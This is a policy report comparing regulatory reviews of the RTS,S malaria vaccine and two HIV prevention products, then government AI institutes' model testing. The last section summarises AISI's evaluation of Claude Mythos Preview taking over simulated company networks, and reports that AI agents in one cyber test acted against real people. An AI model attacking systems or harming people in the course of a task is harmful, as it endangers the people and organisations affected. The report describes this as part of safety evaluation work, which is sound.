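In the trial, the vaccine tended to prevent a smaller percentage of cases where transmission was high, but it prevented more cases. For example, if children in one district average one case of malaria each over four years, an efficacy of 40 per cent prevents 400 cases per 1,000 children. In a district where they average five cases each, an efficacy of 30 per cent prevents 1,500. In the trial, four doses prevented between 205 and 6,565 cases per 1,000 older children, depending on the site.

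The committee also considered children with HIV, whom an ordinary European review might have overlooked. In a separate study of 200 children with HIV, about half received RTS,S. They had more fever after vaccination, and the vaccine appeared to work less well in them, but the CHMP concluded that children with HIV could receive it. Regulators had no such evidence for rifapentine, the tuberculosis drug whose trial excluded HIV-positive patients.

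The CHMP's experts thought the vaccine was unlikely to have caused the meningitis cases but could not rule it out. The committee listed meningitis and rebound as potential risks. Its list of safety concerns did not include cerebral malaria or deaths among girls.

GSK had to submit safety reports every year and carry out several studies, including:

- a follow-up of trial participants for severe malaria until the end of 2016, to look for a rebound
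- a comparison of meningitis, hospital admissions and deaths before and after the vaccine's introduction, and between vaccinated and unvaccinated children
- surveys of malaria infection and of whether families continued to use other protection
- a trial of the vaccine alongside measles, rubella and yellow fever vaccines.

The comparison after introduction was the main safety study, with results due in 2023, but it could begin only once a country was vaccinating children routinely. The EMA had judged the evidence good enough for routine vaccination to start, but WHO's advisers were less sure.

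### What the opinion left open

In its July news release, *First malaria vaccine receives positive scientific opinion from EMA* (2015), the European Medicines Agency left licensing to national regulators. It left WHO to consider whether health services could deliver the vaccine, whether countries could afford it, and how its value compared with that of other malaria measures. In its summary of the opinion (European Medicines Agency, 2015), the agency also advised that use follow official recommendations that take local malaria patterns into account.

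| Question | The EMA's position in July 2015 |
|---|---|
| Is the vaccine's quality acceptable? | Yes |
| Does it reduce malaria in young children? | Yes, modestly and for a limited time |
| Does it cause meningitis? | Unlikely, but GSK must study it |
| Does missing the fourth dose make severe malaria more likely later? | Unclear; GSK must study it |
| Does it increase cerebral malaria or deaths among girls? | Not on the list of safety concerns |
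| Does it prevent deaths? | Models suggested that it would |
| Can clinics deliver four doses? | Outside the assessment |
| Is it affordable and cost-effective? | Outside the assessment |

WHO's advisory groups on immunisation and malaria jointly considered the vaccine in October 2015. They recommended three to five large pilot projects and described the fourth dose as the primary question, according to WHO (2015). Children needed the first three doses at ages when many had no other vaccination due, and had to return for the fourth near their second birthday.

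Jon Abramson, who chaired the immunisation group, told Medical Xpress (2015) that without the fourth dose the vaccine's efficacy essentially went back to zero. This was true for severe malaria over the whole trial, but three doses still prevented about a quarter of all malaria cases. Abramson also expected the pilots to help determine the risks of meningitis and cerebral malaria.

WHO adopted the recommendation in January 2016. It limited the pilots to children who were at least five months old at the first dose, although the EMA had found that the benefits outweighed the risks from six weeks of age. Both bodies had seen that the vaccine worked less well in infants, but WHO had to decide whether vaccinating them was a sensible use of a health service's time and money.

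Some researchers thought WHO was testing the wrong use of the vaccine. In *The Future of the RTS,S/AS01 Malaria Vaccine*, Gosling and von Seidlein (2016) proposed adding it to elimination campaigns in places with little malaria, where its high but brief early protection might be enough to interrupt transmission. Children in areas of constant transmission need protection for years.

### Three African regulators and a pilot in 158 areas

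In December 2015, WHO invited African health ministries to take part in the pilots. Ten countries responded, and WHO selected Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, all of which had hosted trial sites. The three countries had moderate or high malaria transmission despite good use of other control measures, and they could monitor safety. Gavi (which funds vaccines for poorer countries), the Global Fund and Unitaid paid for the pilots, and GSK donated up to 10 million doses.

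The three countries still had to make their own decisions. In May 2018, nearly three years after the EMA's opinion, the African Vaccine Regulatory Forum convened a joint review by their regulators, according to WHO's *Malaria* (2020). The regulators authorised the vaccine that month, but only in the pilot areas, according to PAHO's *First malaria vaccine in pilot introduction in selected areas in Africa*. They also considered the deaths among girls. The EMA reviewed this finding too and concluded that it was probably due to chance but needed monitoring.

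*Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) describes the evaluation. The immunisation programmes divided the pilot regions into 158 areas, each with about 100,000 people and 4,000 births a year. Half of the areas would introduce the vaccine in 2019 and the others would wait. A statistician drew up allocations that balanced the two groups for malaria, vaccination coverage and health facilities, and a community representative in each country picked one of these allocations at random.

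Vaccination began in Malawi and Ghana in April 2019 and in Kenya that September. Staff in 18 hospitals looked for severe malaria and meningitis, and local surveillance teams recorded child deaths throughout the pilot regions.

Areas can differ in how much malaria they have or how well they report it, so the researchers used children of other ages as a reference. Suppose the vaccinating areas record 80 severe cases among children of vaccine age and 100 among other children, while the comparison areas record 100 in each group. The ratios are 0.8 and 1, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.8, a reduction of 20 per cent. This measures the effect on all children of vaccine age, including those never vaccinated.

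### What the pilots found

By the end of April 2021, more than 650,000 children had received at least one dose and almost 495,000 had received three. In household surveys, first-dose coverage was 73 to 79 per cent and third-dose coverage was 62 to 66 per cent. Clinics gave some of these doses during the Covid-19 pandemic.

| Outcome in areas with the vaccine | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
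|---|---|---|
| Meningitis admissions | 37% lower | 78% lower to 79% higher |
| Cerebral malaria admissions | 3% higher | 39% lower to 74% higher |
| Severe malaria admissions | 32% lower | 5% to 51% lower |
| Deaths except from injury | 9% lower | 0% to 18% lower |

The vaccine's effect on mortality was also similar for girls and boys. The ratio between the two effects was 1.03 (interval 0.88 to 1.21).

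The evidence is strongest on meningitis. The trial had suggested an eightfold risk in the first 20 months. Even with a quarter of children in the vaccinating areas unvaccinated, such a risk would have raised meningitis admissions about sixfold, far above the interval. The result for cerebral malaria is less decisive. If vaccination doubled the risk, as the trial's counts suggested, admissions would rise by about 75 per cent at this coverage, which is roughly the upper limit of the interval, and a smaller increase remains possible. This is less troubling because severe malaria, which includes cerebral malaria, fell overall.

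The reductions in severe malaria and deaths are averages over areas where more than a third of children had not completed three doses. If those children did not benefit, severe malaria fell by about half and deaths by about 14 per cent among children who completed all three. These estimates are rough, and the confidence interval for the reduction in deaths just reaches zero. But this was evidence on mortality that the phase 3 trial could not provide.

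In October 2021 WHO recommended RTS,S for children in areas of moderate to high transmission. Researchers had not yet been able to evaluate the fourth dose, the main reason for the pilots. According to *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme*, WHO's advisers had earlier agreed on a framework that put safety and impact first, because countries could probably correct delivery problems later. This change of mind was sensible, since severe malaria had already fallen with three doses, although two years of data could not exclude a later rebound.

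Fourth-dose coverage varied by country in 2023 (WHO, 2024). In Ghana, estimated coverage was 83 per cent for both the first and fourth doses, while in Kenya it was 83 per cent for the first and 50 per cent for the fourth. These estimates come from clinic records, which are usually less reliable than household surveys, and the first and fourth doses went to different children.

### The dispute over consent

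Health workers in the pilots did not ask parents for written consent. Critics objected that the programme was research, because it assigned areas at random and was designed to test, among other things, whether the vaccine made girls more likely to die. Researchers normally need consent for such a study from the participants or their parents.

WHO replied in March 2020 that RTS,S was not experimental, since regulators had approved it, and that the countries were offering it like any other childhood vaccine. Parents could refuse the vaccine. They were told at clinics and community meetings about its benefits, risks and four-dose schedule, and that this was a pilot introduction. WHO's ethics committee and committees in each country had approved the evaluation.

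The reply is right that countries often introduce licensed vaccines in stages and study the results without individual consent. Asking for signatures might also have discouraged some parents, making the pilots a poor test of routine delivery. But the regulators had authorised the vaccine only where the pilots were taking place, so their approval gives less support than it seems to for treating the vaccine as routine. WHO did not say whether the leaflets and talks mentioned the deaths among girls. A parent of a daughter could reasonably have wanted to know about them, even if the finding was probably due to chance, and clinics could have explained this without requiring a signature.

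### What the delay cost

More than six years passed between the EMA's opinion and WHO's general recommendation. Abramson said in 2015 that the vaccine could save "well over 100,000" lives. That total depends on how many children receive the vaccine and for how long, so it does not give the number of lives lost to each year of delay.

In the pilot areas, the programme aimed to vaccinate about 360,000 children a year. In the trial, four doses prevented 40 hospital admissions for malaria per 1,000 children over about four years. At that rate, starting a year earlier would have prevented about 14,000 admissions in the pilot areas. This is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that every child receives all four doses and that the vaccine works as well as it did in the trial. Across the whole continent, an earlier start could have prevented many times more admissions.

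The main defence of the pilots is that they settled whether the safety signals were real. If the difference in girls' deaths had been real, vaccinating 180,000 girls a year could have led to roughly 2,000 extra deaths in each year's group. Discovering this after widespread use might also have damaged parents' trust in other vaccines. In 2015 nobody could rule out that the difference was real, and the trial had not shown that the vaccine saved lives.

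That argument justifies an evaluation, but not all of the delay. WHO, the funders, the regulators and the three countries took 45 months after the EMA's opinion to get the vaccine to the first child in the pilots. That was almost twice as long as the roughly 24 months of data collection the researchers then needed for their main safety findings. Some preparation was unavoidable, since hospitals needed better laboratories and the work needed funding. But the EMA had known since at least 2014 that its review might end in a positive opinion, and GSK's required safety study also needed countries to start vaccinating. Agreeing earlier on where and how to vaccinate could have saved time without giving up the safety checks.

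An immediate general recommendation would not have got the vaccine to every child either. Asante and colleagues warned that supplies of RTS,S would fall far short of the doses needed. The 10 million donated doses were enough for 2.5 million children at four doses each. A firm recommendation in 2015 might have encouraged more production, but increasing it would have taken years, and the first doses would still have gone to a limited number of places. The pilots distributed doses in a way that allowed a comparison, which kept the vaccine from fewer children than it would have if supplies had been plentiful.

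### Rollout and the second vaccine, R21

WHO prequalified RTS,S in 2022. All three pilot countries secured support from Gavi to continue vaccinating after the pilots ended in 2023, and Ghana received approval to expand beyond the pilot areas. By the end of 2025, more than 20 African countries offered a malaria vaccine in routine immunisation.

Many of them use R21, a vaccine from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India. It targets the same parasite protein as RTS,S but contains a different adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Ghana's regulator licensed R21 in April 2023, and Nigeria's followed the same month. Both acted without an EMA opinion and before WHO recommended the vaccine that October. WHO prequalified it in December.

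This reversed the earlier order, in which African regulators waited for a Western approval. In 2015 the EMA had described its positive opinion on RTS,S as a prerequisite for WHO's policy recommendation, but in 2023 WHO recommended R21 without such an opinion. WHO's *Malaria vaccine* (2024) covers both vaccines in one set of recommendations for children in malarial areas, and gives priority to areas of moderate and high transmission.

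R21 had an easier path partly because RTS,S came first. By 2023 regulators had two years of published or shared findings on RTS,S, a closely related vaccine, in hundreds of thousands of children, and WHO knew that clinics could deliver the first three doses. Ghana's regulator had taken part in the 2018 joint review and overseen a pilot. Its decision to license R21 shows that a capable African regulator can license a malaria vaccine without the EMA, but a vaccine with no predecessor would have been a harder test.

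## Two HIV prevention products before both agencies, 2020 to 2026

The EMA and the FDA mostly review different products for other countries, which makes their judgements hard to compare. Two HIV prevention products went to both agencies. The EMA recommended the dapivirine vaginal ring in 2020, but the developer withdrew its FDA application the following year. Both agencies accepted lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year.

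Both products are forms of pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), in which people without HIV take antiretrovirals to avoid infection. The FDA approved an earlier form, the daily pill Truvada, for prevention in 2012. Truvada works well in people who take it regularly, but many women in sub-Saharan Africa find it difficult to do so. *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* (Murombedzi, Chirinda and colleagues, 2023) lists the number of pills, stigma, fear of violence from partners and dissatisfaction with PrEP services among the reasons.

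### The trials of the dapivirine ring

The ring is a flexible silicone device that releases the antiretroviral dapivirine into the vagina over a month. The International Partnership for Microbicides (IPM), a non-profit organisation, developed it and helped run two phase 3 trials, ASPIRE and The Ring Study. Researchers randomly assigned about 4,500 women in Malawi, South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe to a ring with the drug or one without it.

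The drug lowered the rate of HIV infection by 27 per cent in ASPIRE and 31 per cent in The Ring Study. Both confidence intervals extended down to a reduction of about 1 per cent, so either trial alone would have been weak evidence. Similar results in two trials make chance a less likely explanation.

Many women did not wear the ring all the time, which probably lowered the averages. Further analysis put the reduction in risk at 50 per cent or more among those who used it most regularly. Two later studies, HOPE and DREAM, gave the ring to all participants, and modelling suggested a reduction of at least 63 per cent in regular users. These higher figures are less reliable than the trial averages because women who wear a ring consistently may also differ in other ways that affect their risk. The later studies also had no comparison group, so the researchers had to estimate how many infections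 would have occurred without the ring.

Murombedzi and colleagues describe the ring's safety record as strong, with no evidence of resistance to this class of drug among women who became infected.

IPM applied to the EMA in 2017. On 24 July 2020 the agency gave a positive opinion for women aged 18 and over who do not or cannot use oral PrEP, or have no access to it. For these women the alternative was often no PrEP, which is close to the comparison in the trials.

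### Why the American application failed

IPM also applied for an ordinary American licence but withdrew the application in December 2021. IPM said the FDA had indicated that the existing data were unlikely to support approval, given the other ways women in the United States could prevent HIV. The FDA does not normally publish its assessment of a withdrawn application, so any explanation of why the two agencies differed is partly guesswork.

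The populations were different. If 4 in 100 African women at high risk would acquire HIV in a year, a ring that cuts the risk by 30 per cent would prevent 120 infections per 10,000 users. In an American group where 1 in 1,000 would acquire HIV, the same ring would prevent 3. Risk also varies within African countries. Murombedzi and colleagues give an annual infection rate of 0.67 per cent for Zimbabwean women aged 15 to 49, at which the ring would prevent about 20 infections per 10,000 users. WHO recommended the ring only for women at substantial risk.

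The alternatives to the ring also differed between the United States and Africa. On 20 December 2021, the month IPM withdrew, the FDA approved cabotegravir, a PrEP injection given every two months after the first doses. In a trial of 3,200 women in seven African countries, those on cabotegravir acquired HIV at a rate about 90 per cent lower than those on Truvada. A woman who could get this injection had much less reason to choose the ring. Hardly anyone in Africa could get it yet, since the first African licence came in July 2022.

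Timing may explain part of the split, because the EMA gave its opinion before the cabotegravir trial in women had results. If the EMA had reviewed the ring in December 2021, it would have had to consider a much better product. It might still have supported the ring, since cabotegravir does not help women whose clinics do not stock it.

The agencies may also have weighed the data differently. In the main trial results, the product prevented fewer than one in three infections, with a wide margin of error, but analyses of regular users suggested it might prevent half or more. American assessors could also have doubted that the results in African women would apply to women in the United States.

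The different populations and alternatives are enough to explain why the agencies differed, and they fit both IPM's account of the feedback and the limits of the EMA's opinion. But the FDA may also have found the evidence of efficacy too weak.

The FDA also had no procedure for recommending the ring to Zimbabwe while declining to license it for the United States. Tentative approval was not available because the FDA had never approved dapivirine, so IPM had to apply for a full American licence. Without one, the ring did not meet PEPFAR's usual requirement of an FDA review, though it did have WHO prequalification, which other buyers accept.

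### How Zimbabwe used the outside reviews

Zimbabwe was the first country to license the ring. WHO had prequalified it in November 2020 and recommended it in January 2021. IPM applied on 23 February to the Medicines Control Authority of Zimbabwe, which approved the ring 133 days later, on 6 July.

The authority carried out only a shortened review, drawing on the EMA's opinion and WHO's prequalification. Its assessors already knew the product, because the authority had approved ASPIRE and HOPE at three Zimbabwean research sites and monitored reports of side effects there. It had also checked some of the manufacturing information at the trial stage.

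A year later Zimbabwe became the first African country to license cabotegravir for prevention, this time relying on the FDA. The application arrived on 28 January 2022 and took 159 days.

| Application | Days to a decision in Zimbabwe |
|---|---|
| Truvada for treatment, approved in 2009 | 1,045 |
| Medicines in general, 2003 to 2015 | Medians between 516 and 1,673 |
| New active substances, 2019 | Median of 473 |
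| Dapivirine ring, 2021 | 133 |
| Cabotegravir for prevention, 2022 | 159 |

Reliance probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the times do not show how much. The median had already fallen by 2019, and Zimbabwe had hosted trials of both new products, so its regulator knew them unusually well. A country that hosted no trial might take longer even with the same EMA report. Murombedzi and colleagues include staff of the regulator and of the research centre that ran the Zimbabwean sites, so they are describing a success that involved their own institutions.

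Zimbabwe's review was also only a small part of the ring's path to approval. The EMA stage took about three years from application to opinion, including any time IPM spent answering questions. Another 214 days, longer than the Zimbabwean review itself, passed before IPM applied in Zimbabwe, while it waited for WHO's prequalification and recommendation. Applying earlier might have saved several months, but the regulator would have had less outside work to use.

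Zimbabwe counts both the EMA and the FDA as reference agencies. It licensed the ring five months before IPM withdrew its FDA application, so it did not have to choose between the two agencies. If the FDA's feedback had come first, Zimbabwe's regulator would have had to ask whether the FDA's doubts concerned the ring itself or its value to American women. The EMA's published reports can help answer such a question, but the FDA's feedback to IPM stayed largely private.

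### Lenacapavir and the EMA's 120-day review

Lenacapavir blocks the protein shell of the virus and stays in the body for months after an injection under the skin. The American company Gilead Sciences developed the drug and tested it for prevention in two large trials. According to *Gilead’s Voluntary License on Lenacapavir* (2025), a briefing by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), it was 100 per cent effective in the trial of women and girls. It cut the risk by 96 per cent in the other trial, whose participants included men, transgender people and non-binary people. Gilead (2025) reported that it prevented more infections than daily Truvada in both trials.

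The FDA approved Gilead's lenacapavir for HIV prevention on 18 June 2025 under the name Yeztugo. Its strong protection leaves less room for disagreement than there was over the ring. Lenacapavir prevents many more infections where HIV is common than where it is rare, but even for a low-risk population, no other drug is obviously better.

Early in 2025, Gilead applied to the EMA for an EU-M4all opinion and a European licence in parallel. The EMA finished its accelerated assessment in 120 days instead of 210. Harvey attributes the speed to strong efficacy, favourable safety data and Gilead's quick answers. The agency also knew lenacapavir already from reviewing it as a treatment for HIV that resists other medicines.

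Experts from WHO and from the regulators of Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uganda, Vietnam, Zambia and Zimbabwe took part. All eight are among the 18 countries where Gilead prioritized registering its own product. The American advocacy group Health GAP had demanded that Gilead disclose which countries it had named in its EU-M4all application. The group feared that slow registration would limit access while Gilead was the only supplier and would later make it harder to register generics.

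HIV testing is one subject such experts could help with. Lenacapavir alone cannot treat an existing infection, and someone who takes it with undiagnosed HIV can develop a resistant virus. The American instructions therefore require testing before every injection, with a test that the FDA has cleared for diagnosing very recent infections. Saiqa Mullick of the South African research institute Wits RHI told Daily Sabah that many poorer countries will use rapid tests. These are cheap and practical, but they can miss an infection from the past few weeks. Even with the FDA's approval for American patients, a regulator in Zambia still has to weigh the harm from a few missed infections against the harm to people who would go without protection if clinics had to wait for a laboratory.

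### Did Gilead have to waive its exclusivity?

The Indian company Dr. Reddy's Laboratories announced on 2 November 2026 that the FDA had tentatively approved its generic lenacapavir. The approval almost certainly required Gilead to waive exclusivity.

The FDA first approved lenacapavir in December 2022, as a treatment for resistant HIV, so Gilead's five years of exclusivity run until December 2027. The tentative approval came more than a year before that date, which the FDA's rules allow only with a waiver.

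Gilead's *Lenacapavir License Agreement* (2024), the standard text for its generic partners, had already committed the company to waive exclusivity so that a licensee could obtain tentative approval. In return, the licensee must accept every American patent listed for lenacapavir. MSF reads the clause the same way. The published agreement is a blank form, so it does not prove that Gilead signed a waiver for Dr. Reddy's, but without one the FDA could not have accepted the application when it did.

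Dr. Reddy's was one of six companies that signed such a licence in October 2024. The licence also bars them from selling the drug for prevention until the FDA or the EMA has approved Gilead's own product for that use. Either agency's decision therefore affects when people in 120 countries can get a generic, even if their national regulator would be willing to act sooner.

The licence leaves out 26 middle-income countries and territories, including Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, even though people in all four took part in one of the prevention trials. MSF found that ten of the 26 had no patent in force, but that the licence's terms could still stop licensed companies from supplying them. The FDA's finding that Dr. Reddy's makes a good product is of little use to patients in Peru if the company isn't allowed to sell it there.

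### The generic's approval and first deliveries

Dr. Reddy's covered both prevention and treatment in a single 505(b)(2) application, and allAfrica reports that combining them secured a priority review. Gilead sells the drug under a different name for each use in the United States, which may explain why Dr. Reddy's did not seek approval for a plain copy.

Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) dates the FDA's decision to October, a few days or weeks before the announcement. The decision came about 16 months after the approval of Yeztugo, whereas the first generic version of dolutegravir took three years.

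In September 2025, Unitaid, which funds the development and introduction of health products for poorer countries, made an agreement with Dr. Reddy's, together with Wits RHI and the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The partners provided money, technical help and advice on the application. In exchange, the company committed to a price of $40 per person per year in the 120 licensed countries, about the same as preventive pills. The American list price of Yeztugo is $28,218. According to research cited by MSF, generic companies could sell the injection for around $40 at a 30 per cent profit if they produced it in large volumes.

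National regulators still have to decide, but Jessica Burry of Unitaid told Reuters (2026) that some countries could do so faster by relying on the FDA's review. Singh's *US FDA grants tentative nod to Dr Reddy's twice-yearly HIV prevention drug* lists WHO prequalification among the remaining steps to wider use.

The first generic supplies reached Zambia on 25 November 2026, according to the Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). The Global Fund expected a delivery to Uganda within days and one to Zimbabwe in early 2027. WPXI's *A generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* reports that people in Zambia should start receiving the drug within three weeks, after a clearance process. Gilead had expected generic supply to begin in 2027 at the earliest.

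Unitaid confirms that Zambia's first supplies include Dr. Reddy's product. A second Indian manufacturer, Hetero, is shipping generic lenacapavir to all three countries, although the FDA had not approved any other company's version when Dr. Reddy's made its announcement. Business News This Week's *Hetero Starts Global Rollout of Generic Lenacapavir* explains that Hetero used the Global Fund's Expert Review Panel. The panel's recommendation lets buyers purchase a product for a limited time while it awaits full approval or WHO prequalification.

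Buying the drug on these terms gets it to people sooner but is riskier than buying it after a full review. Lenacapavir can remain in the body for a year or longer after the last injection, and nobody can remove a faulty dose, whereas a patient can stop taking a faulty pill. An injection with too little of the drug could also leave the person unprotected without their knowing it. Demand well above supply is a good reason to accept some of this risk, provided the full reviews follow quickly.

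Gilead's product uses two vials for each six-monthly dose. If Hetero's vials are the same size, its first shipment of 300,000 is enough to protect only 75,000 people for a year. Hetero says it can make 15 million vials annually, which would be enough for 3.75 million people. New users also need four tablets over the first two days, which Gilead will supply until Hetero introduces its own in early 2027.

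### PEPFAR since January 2025

A tentative approval is worth less to a manufacturer if PEPFAR buys less, and American policy has changed since January 2025.

On 20 January 2025 the new US administration paused foreign aid. A waiver in February allowed PEPFAR to resume HIV treatment but limited PrEP to pregnant and breastfeeding women. In July the State Department took over the remaining programmes of USAID, the US aid agency that had managed much of PEPFAR's work. In its global health strategy of September 2025, the department promised to keep paying for medicines and other supplies during the 2026 financial year and to move costs to recipient governments over the following years.

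The FDA's procedure remained in place after these changes. Singh reports that Dr. Reddy's received its tentative approval under the FDA's PEPFAR programme, and Daily Sabah describes the approval as part of a long-standing practice for drugs the US government provides abroad. There is no sign that PEPFAR has dropped the requirement for FDA review.

However, manufacturers can no longer be as confident that PEPFAR will buy an approved product in large quantities for everyone who could benefit. Dr. Reddy's product is for adults and adolescents who weigh at least 35 kilograms and are at risk of acquiring HIV through sex. When the State Department announced its lenacapavir programme in September 2025, it said the programme would focus on pregnant and breastfeeding women. A sex worker or a gay man may be at much higher risk and meet every medical condition in the FDA's approval, yet fall outside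 the group the programme mainly buys for.

The effect of the cuts on new infections is harder to establish. Health GAP blamed the US retreat from prevention for a rise in global estimates from 3,500 to 5,800 new infections a day. The higher figure equals about 2.1 million a year, but in November 2026 Reuters still gave 1.3 million, or about 3,600 a day. The cuts may well have caused infections, but these figures do not show how many.

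The United States continues to buy Gilead's own version. In September 2025 Gilead (2025) described agreements with PEPFAR and the Global Fund to supply up to two million people at no profit until generic companies could meet demand. By late 2026 the two buyers had brought the drug to 17 countries, and Gilead expected 24 by the end of the year.

The Global Fund is paying for the first generic deliveries. In Zimbabwe, the United Nations Development Programme is buying Hetero's version with the Fund's money. American policy still matters because the United States has been the Fund's largest donor. But the Fund does not rely only on FDA review, so a slow FDA decision would not necessarily keep a generic from patients.

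Other donors have also made the manufacturers less dependent on a PEPFAR order. Dr. Reddy's had the agreement with Unitaid and its partners, while Hetero had advance funding and guaranteed sales volumes from the Gates Foundation. Donors made similar agreements before 2025, so the PEPFAR cuts may not be the reason for these two.

Demand is far larger than current purchases. Head Topics' *First Generic Lenacapavir HIV Prevention Drug Arrives in Zambia* cites Global Fund data showing that more than 189,000 people in ten countries had received a first dose by November 2026. It also reports that the Fund and the US government jointly aim to reach at least three million people by the end of 2028. At $40 each, the drug for that many people would cost $120 million a year. Carolyn Amole of the Clinton Health Access Initiative told Daily Sabah that 20 million people need PrEP, which would cost $800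 million a year before tests, staff and clinics. She said the money to buy the drug for everyone had not yet been found.

### The two designs compared

The EMA assessed lenacapavir, Gilead's new medicine, with regulators from countries where people would use it. The FDA then checked whether Dr. Reddy's could make an acceptable generic version, which buyers needed to know before ordering it. Only the EMA had a procedure suited to the question African regulators were asking about the ring.

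| | EMA opinion under EU-M4all | FDA tentative approval for PEPFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Whose standards? | European standards for quality, safety and efficacy | American standards for quality, safety and efficacy |
| Which products? | New medicines and vaccines as well as versions of known ones | Versions of HIV drugs that the FDA has already approved |
| Which population? | The people outside the EU who will take the medicine | No separate judgement for each country; the FDA relies on its findings about the original drug |
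| Who takes part? | EMA committees, with non-voting experts from WHO and target countries | FDA staff, with no formal role for target countries |
| What decision follows? | WHO may list the medicine, and national regulators decide whether to license it | PEPFAR and other programmes may buy the drug, and national regulators decide whether to license it |
| Who pays for the review? | The company, unless the EMA waives the fee | The company; the FDA can waive the fee for 505(b)(2) applications but not for plain copies |
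| Who pays for the product? | No buyer is built into the procedure | PEPFAR, the Global Fund and similar programmes |
| Who keeps the review current? | The company reports changes and side effects; the EMA assesses changes with WHO | The company submits changes and monitors safety; the FDA reviews the changes |
| Dapivirine ring | Positive opinion in July 2020 | Not eligible; IPM withdrew its application for a full licence in December 2021 |
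| Lenacapavir for prevention | Positive opinion on Gilead's product in 2025 | Tentative approval of Dr. Reddy's generic, announced in November 2026 |

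## Whom AI institutes have tested models for, 2023 to 2026

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, for example to find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber attack or make a biological weapon. The EMA and the FDA review medicines so that someone, at home or abroad, can decide whether to license or buy them. The British and American institutes don't license AI models, and usually no decision of this kind depends on their tests. Their published evaluations are mostly for their own governments, AI developers and readers at home.

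### Names and duties

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists study how AI could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyber attacks, and how it could undermine human control. He said they were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". A foreign government worried about how a model treats its ethnic minorities should therefore not expect an answer from AISI.

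The institute passes its findings to developers, who can strengthen their safeguards before release. It does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, its findings are not binding.

The American equivalent, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has changed its name twice. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. By 24 November 2026, when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

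According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's duties are to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for risks to national security, and assess "adversary" systems for security flaws and foreign influence. The centre also represents American interests abroad, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In a March presentation, NIST (2026) said one of the centre's focus areas was shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI.

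These last two duties are hard to combine with reviewing models for other countries. If Kenya asked the centre whether an American model was safe to use in Kenyan schools, the centre would be assessing the model while also being expected to support its adoption there and keep Kenyan regulation light. The EMA has no such duties under its procedure for medicines outside the EU. A foreign regulator would have good reason to check the centre's measurements, although the conflict does not make them wrong.

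Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

### How the institutes get access to models

A company that wants an EMA opinion has to submit a dossier, but an AI developer can refuse to let the British institute test its model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has no legal power to compel access and relies on developers' goodwill.

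The American centre depends on voluntary agreements too. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The agreements allow testing before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

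The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that were not yet public. The British institute had tested 22 models by January 2026 but had published detailed results on only two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Raconteur. Other governments therefore see only part of what the institutes learn.

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. There were also reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation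 of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name them all. Even one of the best-funded institutes can lose access to new models, and countries that rely on its results can then lose those results.

The American government can also restrict who uses a model, although the centre doesn't license any. In June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Through such a restriction, it can decide whether a model is deployed in other countries before they have begun to consider the question.

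Money and safety also limit the work. The American centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests in real time. It resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

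### The British tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Britain's AISI tested how well the model could break into computer systems and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The first set of tests consisted of "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

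The second test was harder because the model had to combine 32 steps to take over a simulated company network that the institute had built, from first exploring it to controlling it completely. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

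AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no defenders and little defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

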